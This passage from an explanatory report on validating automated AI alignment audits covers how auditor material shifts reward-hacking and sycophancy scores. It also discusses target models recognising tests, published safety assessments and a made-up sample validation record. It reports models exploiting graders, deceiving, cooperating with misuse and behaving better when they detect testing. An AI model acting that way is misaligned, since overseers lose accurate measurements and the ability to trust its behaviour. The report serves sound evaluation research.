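| | Grok, DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| | Grok, Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| | GPT-5.6, Grok | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| | Grok, DeepSeek | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
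| | Grok, Grok | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmful compliance | Grok, DeepSeek | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| | Grok, Grok | 6.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from running the harmful-compliance audits unless it had the codebase, so the analysis leaves out those two pairs.

The benchmark transcripts raised reward hacking scores in all four pairs. The codebase lowered them in the two pairs with Grok as auditor but made little difference in the other two, where scores were already close to the minimum. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

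These scores are averages, but they limit how many runs could have passed a threshold. When Grok audited itself for reward hacking with nothing extra, at most 12 of the 20 runs could have scored 7 or more. With the codebase, at most one could have, and with the transcripts, at least 15 must have. A developer who counted scores of 7 and above could therefore have published a rate of at most 5% with the codebase or at least 75% with the transcripts, for the same target model and judges.

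Even comparisons between models could change. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor and nothing extra, DeepSeek looked more sycophantic than Grok (5.7 against 3.4). With the codebase, Grok did (5.0 against 4.1), although with only 20 runs each, the reversal could be due to chance.

The transcripts themselves seem to have caused little of the rise in reward hacking scores. They came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which describes how a model might cheat by deleting failing tests. When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract, scores rose nearly as much as with both. On another team's reward hacking scenarios, which were worded differently, the transcripts had no effect, while a library of codebases still lowered scores in three of the four pairs.

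These results don't show which score was right. The codebase lowered reward hacking in two pairs, the same two in which the judges' realism ratings rose (from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5). Perhaps the target model cheats less in realistic projects, and the lower score is closer to its ordinary behaviour. Or perhaps the codebase tied the auditor to a setting with fewer chances to cheat, which made the audit less sensitive. The higher scores with the abstract are also ambiguous. The auditor may have become better at finding reward hacking, or it may have copied the benchmark's impossible tasks, which real users seldom set.

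The study had no human labels, and the three judges agreed only moderately (alpha of 0.63 to 0.75), so judge errors may also explain some of the differences. A test on planted-behaviour models would help identify the cause. If the auditor's new material raises scores on the planted model but not on its clean copy, the audit has become more sensitive. If scores rise on both, the audit may only be raising more false alarms.

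Slater and colleagues recommend piloting an audit with several auditors. Bloom's results also depended on which model ran the conversations, so a change of auditor is a good reason to repeat the planted-model test even if the judge stays the same.

### Target models that recognise a test

If a target model recognises that it is being tested, an audit can become less sensitive even though the judge remains perfectly accurate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of an audit's scenarios, it will misbehave in 6% of them. A perfect judge will report 6%, and human labellers will agree with every verdict. If the next version recognises 80% of the scenarios, the reported rate will fall to 3.6%, even though the model would behave no better in real use.

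For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways of making recognition less common. One was a filter, in which a language model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and returns it for a rewrite if it seems implausible. The other was rewriting the seeds by hand to add specific names and places, remove wording that implied a lack of oversight, and make the opportunities to misbehave less obvious.

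They tested both on ten target models, with two auditors and three judges. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds reduced recognition by a median of 21.7%, the filter by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. In the example above, a 47.3% reduction would lower recognition from 50% to about 26% and raise the measured rate from 6% to 7.9%, still below the true 10%.

These figures count only cases in which the target model wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic expects that the model also recognised tests without saying so less often, but has no firm evidence of how much less. Some clues cannot be removed because they are part of the temptation. For example, a scenario about misusing secret information has to give the model secret information, even if that looks unusual.

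For most target models, rates of misbehaviour stayed about the same after the changes. Recognising the tests may have had little effect on these models' behaviour, or they may have still recognised the tests without mentioning it. The main exception was the fall in unprompted initiative mentioned earlier, so making a test more realistic can remove one cause of misses and add another.

Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of metagaming, which roughly means reasoning about the test instead of the task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated the problem. The experiments suggest that the direction of this effect depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning if it thinks the warning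 is part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each one would misbehave.

OpenAI also has different models continue the same de-identified real conversations, which contain fewer signs of being artificial. But if the model uses tools, another language model has to simulate their responses, and inconsistencies can reveal that it is a test. Scenarios that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so each new target model needs a new realism check. Counting how often the model mentions a test is a useful start, but a low count doesn't rule out that the model recognises tests without saying so.

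### What the guidance asks for

The International Network, whose members include the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It recommends the same check for language models that scan transcripts for cheating or signs that a model has recognised a test. Evaluators should keep the full logs of both the target model and the judge, and record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. With those records, a team can rescore old transcripts when it changes its judge and tell whether a new result comes from a new model or a new judge.

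The guidance mainly covers capability tests. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, including most of Petri's tests of safety behaviours. It also leaves out agents, although it notes that many of the same practices apply to them.

The document builds on the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency. Anyone who relies on the draft may want to check whether NIST has revised it. The International Network takes three principles of evaluation design from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. Comparability includes using the same grader and scoring criteria for every model.

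This matters for published claims because, as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains, when the company describes a model as safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations someone built. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic gives developers three priorities: define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Anthropic also recommends measuring both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusals. The target model can make either error, and a grader can miss or wrongly report either one.

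In its wellbeing guidance, Anthropic asks researchers to compare graders with expert labels, report the agreement, and consider using a judge model different from the ones under test. It lists models grading themselves or related models as a common problem.

Measuring how often a judge agrees with people is a weaker requirement than measuring two error rates for each behaviour. If the behaviour appears in 5% of a representative sample, a judge that never flags anything will agree with people 95% of the time.

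Anthropic recommends at least 100 distinct items for a complex evaluation with several turns, but 100 can be too few to measure an evaluator's sensitivity to a rare behaviour. At a base rate of 5%, experts who labelled one transcript from each item would find only about five positives.

Some developers publish both rates. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation immediately after each of its replies. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

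This is much more useful than a single agreement figure, but the reference was another automated tool, not people, so misuse that both tools miss doesn't count as a miss. The method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, and if the stronger classifier missed any of it, correct flags may have counted as false positives. The headline figures combine many kinds of harm, so they don't give the rates for any one of them. Because the target model is also the judge, every new model changes both and needs a new validation.

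### Two published assessments

The system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's safety report on that model, relied heavily on other Claude models. An automated audit of about 2,600 sessions used two auditors, Claude Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse requests. Opus 4.7 also summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could look for worrying behaviour, and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

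Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit the judge's biases, and it tested whether Claude judges scored work more favourably when told that Claude had produced it. That is a good test for favouritism, but not for blind spots the judge shares with the model. Human labels would reveal those, and an unrelated judge might too. The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, an AI testing company, also evaluated the model. Their work makes the assessment more independent, although it covered fewer scenarios than Anthropic's.

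The card contains mixed evidence on whether the model recognised tests. When asked, Opus 4.8 distinguished test transcripts from real ones with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. It spontaneously mentioned being tested more often than Opus 4.7 in one set of sabotage scenarios (26.3% against 21.7%) but less often in another (1.2% against 3.4%). A team that tracked only the second set would have concluded that recognition was becoming a smaller problem.

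Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse rose moderately, which suggests that ordinary tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. But suppressing an unrelated pattern reduced mentions of testing about as much, so disturbing the model's internals may have been enough to change its behaviour.

Another result gives a rough idea of how much a judge can miss by reading only what a model writes. In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. An analysis of its internal activity found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5%. If all of those were real cases, a judge reading the written reasoning could have caught at most a fifth of them. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic considers some of the 0.5%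 harmless and the figure depends on how the researchers worded their prompt.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on evidence of this kind to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

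That doubt is about sensitivity. If an assessment would probably give the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model, the result provides little reassurance, however accurately each judge scored its transcripts. Jurkovic and colleagues had also seen examples omitted from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, so it did not measure the error rates again. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, but the reviewers report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed.

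Anthropic had recognised some of these problems. Its report includes evaluations of its automated monitoring, and lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Five days before the review, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings. Anthropic argues that it can't release everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators with that much access could check the labels and error rates without making the transcripts public.

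Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a broader objection. Both Anthropic and METR, in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, rely on the claim that current assessments would reveal serious misalignment. Redwood argues that neither tests of models' abilities nor auditing games, in which investigators look for planted behaviours, strongly support that claim. The AuditBench results give some reason to agree, because success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour.

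### A validation record

A short record for each behaviour would let readers see what a team measured and whether the results still apply. The example below is made up and uses the earlier definition of sycophancy in code review.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | By its final verdict, the target model has dropped a correct objection to the code, with no new technical reason, after the user shows that they want approval |
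| Unit and cut-off | Whole transcript; level 2 or 3 on the four-level scale counts as positive |
| Judge | Judge model J, October 2026 version, prompt 4, flags scores of 7 or more; different developer from the target model |
| Auditor and scenarios | Auditor A, scenario set 2, English only, no extra material |
| Target model | Model T, version 1, not trained against this judge |
| Material | 4,000 transcripts, one per scenario |
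| Labelled sample | All 240 flagged transcripts and a random 470 of the 3,760 unflagged ones; none used for tuning |
| Labellers | Two programmers who could not see the judge's verdicts, and a third for disagreements; the first two agreed on 89% |
| Raw counts | 156 of 240 flagged and 9 of 470 unflagged transcripts were sycophantic |
| Sensitivity | 68% (95% interval 54% to 80%) |
| Specificity | 97.8% (97.2% to 98.2%) |
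| "Maybe" labels | 14 flagged and 2 unflagged, counted as negative; counting them as positive gives 66% and 98.1% |
| Reported rate | 6.0% flagged; 5.7% after correction (4.9% to 7.3%) |
| Whole audit | Fails a model with 15 or more flags in 400 scenarios; failed a model planted at 5% in 13 of 20 audits and its clean copy in 1 of 20 |
| Recognition of tests | Mentioned in 200 transcripts, of which the judge flagged 1.5%; it flagged 6.2% of the rest |
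| Recheck | Rescore 100 labelled transcripts monthly; repeat the relevant test after any change to the judge, auditor, target model, scenarios or language |

The flagged share is close to the corrected rate only because the 84 false alarms nearly cancel out the estimated 72 misses. The judge still misses almost a third of cases.

The whole-audit entry points to a different problem: the scenarios probably bring out the planted model's behaviour less than 5% of the time. If they brought it out 5% of the time, about 95% of audits should have failed the model, given these error rates, but only 13 of 20 did. The team should improve the scenarios before it treats a low score on another model as good news.
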